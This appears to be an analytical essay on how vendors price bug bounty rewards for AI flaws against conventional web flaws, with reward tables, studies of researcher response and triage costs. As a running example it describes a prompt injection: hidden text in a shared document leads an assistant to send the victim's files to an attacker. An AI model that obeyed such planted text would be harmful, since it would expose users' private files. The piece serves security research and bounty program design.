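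| Critical flaw, high-quality report | Copilot, May 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, February–March 2026 | Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Code injection or remote code execution | $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

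In November 2026, the maximum AI awards in Dynamics 365 and Power Platform were still $30,000 for critical flaws and $20,000 for important ones. Microsoft uses the same AI classification for these products as for Copilot. If the leak of the victim's address had happened in a Copilot Studio agent, and Microsoft had again graded it as important, the researcher could have earned $20,000 instead of $6,000.

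Microsoft hasn't explained the difference. It may be trying to attract AI researchers to products that few of them would otherwise test. Anyone can open Copilot and start typing, whereas testing an agent in Copilot Studio means setting up a trial environment and learning how the product works. The sensitive company and customer records in business applications are a less likely explanation, because they would be a reason to raise all the awards. Information disclosure pays the same $12,000 in both programs, and remote code execution pays less in Dynamics 365 than code injection does in Copilot.

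## AI rewards against standard web rewards

The simplest way to compare vendors is to look at what each would pay for a report of the same attack. Suppose an attacker shares a document containing hidden text. When the victim asks an AI assistant to summarize the document, the hidden text makes the assistant send the victim's files to the attacker. Every permission check works, so the attack depends entirely on prompt injection.

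The table shows the most each vendor offers for this kind of AI flaw, before multipliers and bonuses, beside its highest base reward for a conventional flaw. SecurityWeek reported the AI figures for Google and OpenAI, and Pogorelec reported OpenAI's conventional figure. A ratio above 1 means the AI reward is higher.

| Vendor | AI maximum | Conventional maximum | AI ÷ conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
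| Adobe | $15,000 (May 2026) | $10,000 (2024) or $15,000 (September 2026) | 1.5 or 1.0 |
| Google | $15,000 | $101,010 | 0.15 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | $8,000 | $30,000 | 0.27 |
| OpenAI | $7,500 | $100,000 | 0.08 |

Adobe has two ratios because its maximum reward for standard web vulnerabilities in May 2026 isn't known. One ratio uses the 2024 maximum that Crouse reported, and the other uses the later maximum from Adobe's current program page. If Adobe's maximum for AI vulnerabilities is still $15,000, it is no longer higher than the standard maximum.

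Microsoft pays less for AI vulnerabilities than for standard web vulnerabilities in Copilot, but not in Power Platform, where a critical prompt injection earns 1.5 times the top award for remote code execution.

These ratios also go out of date quickly. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google cut its Chrome browser rewards in May 2026, then in October quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption (a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with a program's memory) to $2,000. Google's $15,000 reward for AI data theft fell from 30 times that base reward to 7.5 times, although the AI program had not changed.

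### The same harm through a web flaw

The highest conventional rewards are for attacks much worse than stealing one person's files. Google offered $101,010 for running code on its servers, which could expose millions of people. Comparing the document attack with that reward makes the AI discount look larger than it is. A fairer comparison is a missing access check that lets the attacker open the same victim's files directly:

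| Vendor | Hidden text in a document | Missing access check | AI ÷ conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe (September 2026 scale, Tier 1) | $1,500 | $1,500 | 1.0 |
| Google | $15,000 | $20,000 | 0.75 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | $4,000 | $20,000 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI | $7,500 | $30,000 | 0.25 |

The Adobe row assumes that Adobe now uses its ordinary scale for AI findings. Both flaws then score 6.5 under CVSS, which is medium severity, because the attacker reads files but doesn't change them. If Adobe decided that the damage spread beyond the AI feature, the document attack would score 7.4 and could earn up to $7,500.

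Google's ratio depends on whose files they are and where they are stored. The $20,000 web reward is for personal information in an application that holds particularly sensitive data. For an ordinary application, Google gives the example of a web flaw that sends someone's saved address to a third party, which earns $13,337, slightly less than the AI reward. If the leaked information is in Google's most sensitive class, the web reward in the more sensitive application rises to $50,000, over three times the AI reward.

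Much of the gap at Microsoft comes from severity grades, because it rates the document attack "important" and the missing check "critical". If both were rated critical, Microsoft would pay $8,000 for the document attack and $20,000 for the missing check, a ratio of 0.4.

The OpenAI row assumes that OpenAI would rate the missing check critical but not exceptional.

### Maximum rewards and typical payments

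Most researchers earn far less than the maximum. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analyzed internal records from Google's programs. In the second half of 2024, when Google offered up to $101,010 for conventional flaws, it paid an average of $4,175 per flaw, about 4% of the maximum. Rewards for flaws in the top tier of products averaged $16,626.

Payments on other companies' programs have been smaller still. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) studied HackerOne programs between 2014 and 2020 and found a median bounty of $367.

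Average payments can also change when the reward table doesn't. Wang and colleagues included two Google programs with stable reward tables, where the average payment rose from $1,783 to $3,142. Researchers may have found more valuable flaws. A vendor with a low maximum reward for AI flaws could therefore still pay more for them on average than for web flaws, if the AI flaws it accepted tended to be serious.

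### Why a vendor might pay more for AI flaws

Adobe justified its premium by citing the skill and effort that AI research takes. This is a good reason to pay more while few people have the skill, but it should weaken as more researchers acquire it, so a premium that made sense in 2024 could be unnecessary by 2027.

AI features' newness is a more complicated reason. A feature that nobody outside the company has tested probably has more flaws left, so each one is easier to find. Sridhar and Ng found that conventional programs receive fewer valid reports as they age. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median program received four. On that evidence, a vendor should be able to start with lower rewards for a new feature and raise them once researchers have found the easy flaws.

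A vendor may still want to pay extra at launch to find flaws before attackers do. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes an economic model built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concluded that bounties help find flaws faster, especially in less mature software. A temporary bonus, such as OpenAI's campaign bonuses, suits this purpose better than a permanent tier.

Some AI products also take a long time to set up. To test an assistant that works with company files, a researcher may need a business account, several fake employees and realistic documents. A higher reward can pay for that time, but the vendor can also do some of the work itself. HackerOne recommends giving researchers test accounts, sample code and a system filled with dummy data.

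### Why a vendor might pay less

Trying an attack on a chatbot takes little effort, since anyone can type a prompt and a script can try thousands of variations. If many people are willing to look for AI flaws for $5,000, a vendor has little reason to offer $15,000.

However, even when attempts are easy, findings can take a lot of work. A researcher might need a few minutes to make an assistant ignore an instruction, then several weeks to turn that into a reliable way to steal another person's files. Attempts can also be easy outside AI. Sridhar and Ng point out that automated scanners can find some conventional flaws at almost no extra cost.

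A vendor may also get less value from an AI report because it can't be sure of fixing the flaw, which is OpenAI's old objection to paying for model safety issues. As a hypothetical example, if removing a flaw is worth $10,000 to a vendor and a report has a 40% chance of leading to a lasting fix, the report is worth $4,000. This argument is weaker for the document attack, because the vendor can stop the assistant from sending files to new addresses even if it can't stop the model from following hidden instructions.

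The best reason to pay less for AI vulnerabilities than for standard web ones is their smaller impact, since most prompt injections affect fewer people than a missing server-side check does. This reason doesn't apply to an injection that spreads by itself.

The arguments for a premium are mostly about how much work it takes researchers to find a flaw, while those for a discount are mostly about how much a report is worth to the vendor. Both can be right. If an AI flaw takes $16,000 worth of work to find and is worth only $8,000 to the vendor, no reward makes sense for both sides, and the vendor would do better to make testing easier or redesign the feature.

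### HackerOne's suggested amounts

HackerOne suggests two scales for AI products. It describes the lower one as a minimum for a product that already has some security and safety controls. The higher one is for a product that has been through extensive testing or needs a complex setup:

| Severity | Lower scale | Higher scale | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 |
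| High | $2,000 | $5,000 | 2.5 |
| Medium | $750 | $2,000 | 2.7 |
| Low | $200 | $500 | 2.5 |

A significantly hardened product may warrant even higher rewards, but HackerOne doesn't give an amount. *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices*, an earlier version of the guide, said the lower scale assumed "some baseline level of testing", so neither scale was meant for an untested product.

HackerOne wants prompt injections that expose private data to be near the top of the table. Its earlier version specified high or critical severity, so the document attack would earn $2,000 to $5,000 on the lower scale and $5,000 to $10,000 on the higher one. Microsoft's $8,000 and OpenAI's $7,500 are less than those companies pay for conventional flaws, but well above HackerOne's lower scale. Adobe's and Google's $15,000 is 50% more than the top of the higher scale.

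The guide also includes a sample table of severity criteria with different amounts: $7,000, $5,000, $1,500 and $500. HackerOne probably intends all these figures as starting points, and it doesn't publish any data showing that they attract enough researchers. It also sells the programs that the guide describes, so it has an interest in persuading companies to run AI bounties and fund them well.

The principle behind HackerOne's scales, raising the reward as flaws become harder to find, is still sensible and fits the evidence that reports decline as a program ages. A vendor that followed this advice would start with low AI rewards and raise them over time. Microsoft instead cut its AI awards in Copilot.

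### What a researcher stands to earn

A researcher who is deciding where to look can compare the expected return per hour:

expected hourly return = chance of a paid finding × reward ÷ hours spent

The following numbers are invented. A researcher has 40 hours and can look for either a web flaw or an AI flaw:

| | Web flaw | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of a paid finding | 5% | 3% |
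| Reward | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected return | $500 | $450 |
| Expected return per hour | $12.50 | $11.25 |

The AI reward is 50% higher, but the researcher would still expect to earn more per hour by looking for the web flaw. To match $12.50 an hour, the AI reward would have to be $12.50 × 40 ÷ 0.03, or about $16,700. Even with the 10% bonus code from Ekoparty, Adobe's maximum reward would be slightly below that.

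Money isn't the only way for the vendor to close the gap. With the reward still at $15,000, either of these changes would have the same effect as paying $16,700:

- Test accounts and documentation cut the search from 40 hours to 36.
- Clearer rules raise the chance of a paid finding from 3% to 3.33%, because the researcher wastes less time on flaws that the program excludes.

Experience also affects the expected return. If a researcher already knows how the AI product works and the next search takes only 30 hours, the expected return rises to $15 an hour. A premium may therefore be more useful for attracting newcomers than for keeping people who already test AI products.

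At the break-even reward of $16,700, searching for AI flaws is still a riskier way to make a living than searching for web flaws. A full-time researcher might make 50 searches in a year. The expected income would be $25,000 either way, but the chance of finding nothing all year is about 8% for web flaws (0.95 to the power of 50) and 22% for AI flaws. A researcher who depends on this income would probably want a higher reward for AI flaws.

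### How researchers respond to higher rewards

The formula treats researchers as if they cared only about money. To test how much money matters, Sridhar and Ng used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs, which had received over 50,000 valid reports. They estimated the price elasticity, the percentage change in reports for each 1% change in the reward, at between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program. By their main estimate, doubling the bounty would add about half a report to the usual four per month.

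Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers were largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience and reputation. They also warned that their estimate of how strongly researchers respond to higher bounties was probably too low because they couldn't control for severity. A program that pays more may receive fewer but more serious reports, which would look like a weak response in their data. They corrected for reverse causation in two other variables but not in the bounty amount, so the estimate could also be too low if programs raised rewards because reports were declining. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe modest bounties work.

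Google's increase in July 2024 is a better test because the date of the change is known and Google graded each flaw. It raised its highest reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. They had data on 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers, and left out flaws from special events and grants:

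| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws per month | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| Average payment | $1,507 | $4,175 | +177% |
| Top-tier flaws per month | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% |
| Average payment for a top-tier flaw | $7,417 | $16,626 | +124% |

The elasticity for all flaws was 37% ÷ 177%, or about 0.2, close to the HackerOne estimate. For top-tier flaws it was about 7.2. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7, also a faster increase than in the average payment for them. Higher rewards seem to have increased the supply of valuable findings much more than the total number of findings.

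The top-tier estimate is very imprecise because it compares only six flaws in 18 months with 20 in six months. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google may also have counted more flaws as top-tier, because its new table explicitly included flaws with "global impact" in that column. The overall increase is also uncertain, because it disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own program in October 2024. The number of valuable findings still rose.

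Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researcher. Professionals depend on the income and seek higher rewards, while incidental researchers report flaws they come across and don't respond much to higher rewards. The formula describes the professionals. After Google raised its rewards, the number of new researchers didn't rise much, but a few of them were highly productive. Existing researchers also shifted toward more valuable flaws. This is encouraging for Adobe, which wanted to attract specialists and doesn't need many.

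Neither study isolates the effect of AI rewards, and no other published study appears to have done so. Sridhar and Ng's data end in January 2020, before these programs existed. Wang and colleagues analyzed rewards for conventional flaws, and their estimates are hard to apply to AI. A 50% premium would bring in 10% more reports at an elasticity of 0.2, and 360% more at 7.2. Google more than tripled its maximum reward, so its experience may be a poor guide to the effect of a 50% premium.

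The closest evidence on AI comes from Google's program for abuse risks, which added new AI products to its scope in 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the program received more reports of exceptional quality that year, and that most of the additional ones were about those products. Their data run to September 2025, a month before Google announced its separate AI reward table. Researchers were evidently willing to do good work on AI flaws before the new rewards existed, although better AI tools for finding flaws may have contributed to the increase.

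### Effort drawn away from web flaws

A premium for AI flaws could lead researchers to stop looking for web flaws. In the invented example, an AI reward of $20,000 would raise the expected return to $15 an hour, so the researcher would switch. For every 1,000 hours researchers moved from web flaws to AI flaws, the vendor would gain 0.75 AI findings and lose 1.25 web findings. The vendor would benefit only if an AI finding was worth at least 1.67 times as much as a web finding.

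Researchers did change targets within Google's conventional program. The share of flaws in its ordinary applications fell from about 29% to 14% after July 2024, which works out to a drop from roughly ten a month to seven. Google had raised the rewards for those applications too, and the maximum for cross-site scripting more than tripled, a larger percentage increase than in the top tier. The formula alone would therefore predict a shift toward ordinary applications for that type of flaw. Researchers may have cared more about the dollar size of the top rewards, or the much larger rewards for breaking into servers may have drawn them to the top tier.

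However, Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of researchers moved between Google's conventional program and the two programs they used for comparison. Google's experts thought that differences in the software made switching hard. Sridhar and Ng likewise found that new HackerOne programs had no significant effect on the number of reports existing programs received. They mention an earlier study that found a drop, but consider its method vulnerable to reverse causation.

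The risk to web testing is probably greatest when one person can easily do both kinds of work. Someone who tests Photoshop's web version for access control flaws could switch to testing its AI Assistant. Web testing loses nothing when a prompt injection specialist who has never looked for web flaws joins Adobe's program.

### Relabeled reports and mixed attacks

When a vendor pays different amounts for AI and web vulnerabilities, researchers have a reason to report a flaw as whichever type pays more. Adobe Stock had a separate reward scale for AI findings in May 2026. Suppose one of its pages fails to filter scripts. A researcher could type a script into a form field and report cross-site scripting, or get a chatbot to write the same script on the page and report an AI flaw. If the form field works just as well, the chatbot is unnecessary for the attack.

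HackerOne's sample criteria show how much a flaw's description can affect its reward. They list insecure output handling, in which a product uses its AI model's output without checking it, as critical and worth $7,000. To check whether a report relabels an ordinary web flaw as an AI flaw, a triager can try the attack without the model. If the attack still works, the flaw is an ordinary web flaw.

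Discounts create the opposite incentive. A researcher would want to present the document attack to OpenAI as a missing permission check, and to Microsoft as information disclosure. Many attacks fit both descriptions, so this isn't necessarily dishonest.

Rewards are hardest to set for attacks that combine AI and conventional flaws. For example, hidden text might make a Google assistant send a malicious command to a database, which wrongly runs it. The prompt injection alone might earn $15,000, but Google offered $50,000 to $75,000 for unrestricted access to a database in its main applications. Google's rules for conventional flaws base rewards on the maximum impact, and its panel will reconsider an amount if the researcher later shows that several flaws work together. These rules, along with Google's promise to pay the highest reward across its abuse and security tables, should favor the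 larger amount.

Where a vendor has no such rule, the amount in dispute depends on the difference between its reward tables. For a critical flaw at Adobe, the difference would be $5,000 if the ordinary maximum was still $10,000 in May 2026. At OpenAI, it is $22,500. A researcher earning the $12.50 an hour in the example would have to search for 1,800 hours to earn that much.

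## What the programs receive and what it costs to read

Google has published more results for its AI rewards than Adobe, Microsoft or OpenAI, though they are still only a handful of totals. In the first year it received about 150 reports and paid $55,000, and one report in six led to important improvements, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. By October 2025 the running total for flaws in AI products had passed $430,000, SecurityWeek reported. For 2025 as a whole, SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* gives these amounts:

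| Google program | Paid in 2025 | Share of the $17.1 million total |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $3.7 million | 22% |
| Cloud | $3.5 million | 20% |
| Android and devices | $2.9 million | 17% |
| AI flaws | $890,000 | 5% |
| Abuse risks other than AI | $482,000 | 3% |
| Open-source software | $327,000 | 2% |

Most of the remaining $5.3 million presumably went to flaws in Google's ordinary web services. AI's real share may be somewhat above 5%, because Google also paid for reports of flaws in the Android version of Gemini and added AI categories to its Chrome program.

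Much of the AI money came from one event in April 2025, when Google invited researchers to Tokyo to attack its AI products and paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The separate AI program, which opened that October, paid another $390,000 by the end of the year according to heise online's *Google*, or $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. If both sums are part of the $890,000, Google paid only $100,000 to $140,000 for all other AI flaws in 2025.

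The new reward table may not account for all of the jump in the last three months. Google held another invitation-only event that October, in Mexico City, and paid $566,000 for 107 reports. AI was one of several targets, so some of that money may be in the AI program's total.

The Tokyo event paid about $5,700 per report. A similar event for Google's cloud products in June paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each.

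OpenAI's security program had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and 409 vulnerabilities a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It rewarded about 200 in that year, roughly as many as in the two years before. OpenAI had raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 at the start of that year, but it also had far more products for people to test.

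In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn found an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months, about 0.6% of the maximum. The Safety Bug Bounty was then a few days old and had rewarded two findings, at an average of $500. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a later total for it.

Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). It did not publish a separate figure for AI. Its Zero Day Quest contest drew nearly 700 submissions and paid $2.3 million. A summary on daily.dev (2026) reports that over 80 of the flaws were high-impact, but Microsoft counted cloud and AI flaws together.

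Adobe has published no results from the AI Bonus Tier. The tier ran for 16 weeks before the program moved to Intigriti, and Adobe mentioned no AI findings when it announced the move. Its review of 2025 named the ten best researchers but gave no payout totals, so the tier might have succeeded without Adobe reporting it.

### What the totals leave out

A vendor's payouts can rise because researchers found more flaws or worse ones, or because the vendor raised its rewards or held an event for researchers. The totals also include only reported flaws, so they don't measure how many remain unreported.

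Vendors could estimate how many flaws have been missed by using duplicate reports. Suppose one group of researchers finds 20 flaws in a feature, another group working independently finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second group found five of the first group's 20 flaws, or a quarter, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 60. Together the groups found 30, so about 30 remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, which is likely, but it would still be more informative than a payout total. None of these vendors publishes the counts needed to make it.

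The share of valid reports is nearly as hard to find. Google rewarded 62 of the 192 reports to its open-source program in 2025, about a third. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities from 7,091 submissions to its Bugcrowd program since December 2017, or 19%, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Both figures are for conventional flaws. The nearest equivalent for AI is Google's first-year figure of one in six, which counts improvements to products rather than valid reports.

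HackerOne's counts cover many companies, but they measure how widely programs cover AI more than how well the rewards work. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, 1,121 programs either had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report, up 270%. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, later told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years, while valid AI vulnerability reports rose 222%. An increase in reports is to be expected with twice as many programs accepting them.

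### The surge of machine-written reports

In 2026 vendors also received a surge of reports produced with AI tools, most of them about conventional flaws. Two large programs changed their terms as a result.

GitHub began in May by requiring a working proof of concept, according to daily.dev. It still welcomed AI-assisted research as long as a person checked the result. In July GitHub (2026) split the program in two, with lower rewards for the public and higher ones for an invitation-only "VIP" group. The new amounts apply to reports made from 27 July 2026:

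| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to join the VIP group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub said its queue was growing and it wanted to reduce "the noise so we can focus on the signal". It also began limiting how many reports people without a track record on HackerOne can submit.

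Google went further with the program for its open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. In March 2026 it began to require stronger proof for some of these projects, such as a fix that the project had already accepted (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the program. Google said the reason was a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

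Google called this a pause and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Researchers can still report some of these flaws through its cloud program, or earn money for improving the code through its Patch Rewards Program.

Neither company was responding to rewards for AI flaws. GitHub's new table has no row for AI flaws, and Google closed part of a program for ordinary software while it paid AI rewards through a different program. The two cases are relevant to AI tiers only because the same people and tools can send reports to any program that advertises a high reward.

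Other programs had similar trouble. Apple limited the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards in January.

Sprague gives a more favorable account. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she said that reports on HackerOne rose 76% in a year while the share of valid reports held steady. HackerOne sells bounty programs, so it has an interest in defending the quality of reports. Still, both accounts could be accurate, because Google's open-source program was open to anyone, whereas many HackerOne programs screen researchers by reputation or invitation.

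### What each valid finding costs

A vendor pays for a finding twice, once to the researcher and once to the staff who read all the reports that led nowhere. The second cost is easy to calculate:

triage time per valid finding = reports received × minutes per report ÷ valid findings

Sophos has published the number of reports it received (7,091) and the number of findings it paid for (1,343), but not how long its staff spend on each report. If we assume an average of 30 minutes, reading takes 7,091 × 30 ÷ 1,343, or about 158 minutes, per paid finding. At $100 an hour for an engineer's time, that costs $264. Sophos has paid $599,695 in rewards, an average of $447 per finding, so reading would add about 59% to the cost of the reward.

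Some reports take much longer to check than the average. Sophos engineers once spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated. If four people spent five hours on it, it took as much time as 40 ordinary reports.

Now suppose a vendor raises its advertised reward. Valid findings go up by a fifth, but the total number of reports doubles:

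| | Reports | Valid findings | Minutes of triage | Minutes per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 3,000 | 150 |
| After | 200 | 24 | 6,000 | 250 |

Each valid finding now takes 67% more staff time. Staff spent 3,000 more minutes to get four more findings, or 12.5 hours for each additional one. The vendor also pays the higher reward on some of the 20 findings it would have received anyway.

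This happens whenever invalid reports grow by a larger percentage than valid ones. If the share of valid reports stays the same, as Sprague says it has on HackerOne, the time per valid finding doesn't change, but the vendor needs 76% more staff time in total. The studies of higher rewards measured valid findings, so their estimates don't show which outcome to expect.

A higher reward attracts weak reports because it makes reports with a lower chance of success worth sending. If a researcher values an hour at $12.50 and needs two hours to write a report, each report costs $25. With a reward of $10,000, a report is worth sending if the chance of payment is above one in 400. Raising the reward to $15,000 lowers that threshold to one in 600. If an AI tool reduces the cost of a report to $1, the thresholds fall to one in 10,000 and one in 15,000.

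In this example, the tool lowers the threshold by a factor of 25, while a 50% premium lowers it by only a third. A premium such as Adobe's would therefore be a minor cause of the flood of reports, though it might well shift more of them to the AI tier.

AI findings probably take even longer to review, because unreliable attacks are slower to confirm or rule out. At 60 minutes per report, the time per valid finding in the last row of the table would be 500 minutes.

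### Filters on low-quality reports

Requiring proof reduces the time staff spend on bad reports. Suppose the vendor with 200 reports spends five minutes checking each one for a working proof of concept, and only 60 pass, including all 24 valid ones. The checks take 1,000 minutes and the full reviews take 1,800, which comes to 117 minutes per valid finding, less than before the vendor raised the reward. Sophos suggests also replaying each attack automatically on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. The same system could run a prompt injection 50 times and record how often it worked, which would give researchers a fairer test than a triager's ten attempts.

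Proving that a flaw is real can also expose customer data, so programs have traditionally told researchers to stop as soon as they have some evidence of it. Sophos expects that vendors will have to let trusted researchers go further under controlled conditions. With an AI assistant, vendors should be able to do this safely by giving researchers test accounts full of invented files.

Quality multipliers such as Google's and OpenAI's do less to reduce the number of invalid reports, because an invalid report earns nothing whatever the multiplier. They can save time on valid reports, but vendors now disagree about what a good report contains. Google's Chrome team wants short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the flaw, because AI has made long ones effortless to write, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. In October, Microsoft instead made a detailed technical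 analysis a condition of full payment for Copilot flaws. Google's approach is better for filtering, because a language model can write a plausible root-cause analysis of a nonexistent flaw but can't give a triager working steps to reproduce it.

Someone can also filter findings before they reach the vendor. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did this for six open-source projects, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. An ordinary vendor can't count on outsiders to be that selective when they lose nothing by sending the rest.

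Invitation-only access and reputation thresholds give outsiders a reason to be selective about what they submit, but the usual objection is that they shut out newcomers. This problem is especially serious for AI tiers. Adobe created its tier to attract "highly skilled AI-focused researchers", and someone who has studied language models for years may never have submitted a bug report.

GitHub lets people below its threshold submit up to four reports while they build a record. Suppose that one accepted report is enough:

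- A spammer whose reports are valid 2% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through.
- A skilled web researcher whose reports are valid half the time has a 94% chance.
- An equally skilled AI researcher has a 68% chance if triagers fail to reproduce half of the valid reports.

By this reasoning, the threshold stops spam well and is only moderately unfair to AI specialists. A vendor could make it fairer by not counting a report against the researcher when the attack is plausible but unreliable.

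Joining GitHub's VIP group costs researchers more in forgone rewards. Someone who qualifies with one critical finding earns $10,000 for it instead of at least $30,000, losing $20,000 or more. Qualifying with seven low-severity findings means forgoing only $5,250 in total. This is an odd incentive for a program that wants better reports rather than more of them, although most skilled researchers would presumably rather find one critical flaw than seven trivial ones.

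Limits on volume can also block good reports. According to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026), Bynario, a seven-person startup in Milan, reached Apple's cap on open reports after using ChatGPT to identify more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks. The cap at first kept the company from reporting a screen-sharing flaw that could expose protected data. Apple later contacted Bynario, investigated the flaw and credited the company's founder when it released a fix. Bynario was looking for conventional flaws, but a cap would also restrict a prompt injection specialist with a backlog of findings.

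For an AI tier, the best of these filters is probably proof that a machine can check, because it tests the report and not the person. Another option is to vet applicants, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their private jailbreak programs, where people who have never reported a bug can get in on their expertise. Vetting also takes staff time, but only once per person.

### Whether cheaper web flaws should make AI flaws worth more

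If AI tools can find many web flaws cheaply, vendors have less reason to pay outsiders for them. The security journalist Brian Krebs has argued that this makes lower payments per report reasonable. He was commenting on the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program for open-source software, which cut its reward for a medium-severity flaw from $1,843 to $297.

Sprague predicted more broadly to McKinsey that the market will pay a much higher premium for complex, high-impact flaws and less for simple ones that AI can handle. Researchers seem to be acting on the same expectation. In a HackerOne survey she cited to Zorz, 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex flaws with higher bounties. Google now applies the idea to Android by prioritizing types of flaw that AI tools have more trouble finding.

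None of them argues that flaws in AI features should earn more as a group. Sprague's examples of what AI tools tend to miss are a refund process that someone can abuse and an approval step that someone can bypass, and both can exist in a product with no AI model. Her argument supports a premium for flaws that are hard to find, and AI flaws would qualify only while machines are bad at finding them. That may not last, since a script can already try thousands of prompts overnight. A vendor that accepts her argument would do better to pay extra for multi-step attacks of any kind than to keep a permanent AI tier.

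Tools that make web flaws easier to find don't always lower the rewards for them, either. Rewards fall when outsiders are reporting flaws that the vendor could have found with the same tools. A vendor that already runs those tools on its own code, as OpenAI does, may have to pay more for the remaining flaws. The November increase, which Pogorelec reported, more than quadrupled OpenAI's typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. Rewards for safety flaws had no matching increase, so the reward for an AI finding at those grades fell by about three quarters relative to the reward for a conventional one.
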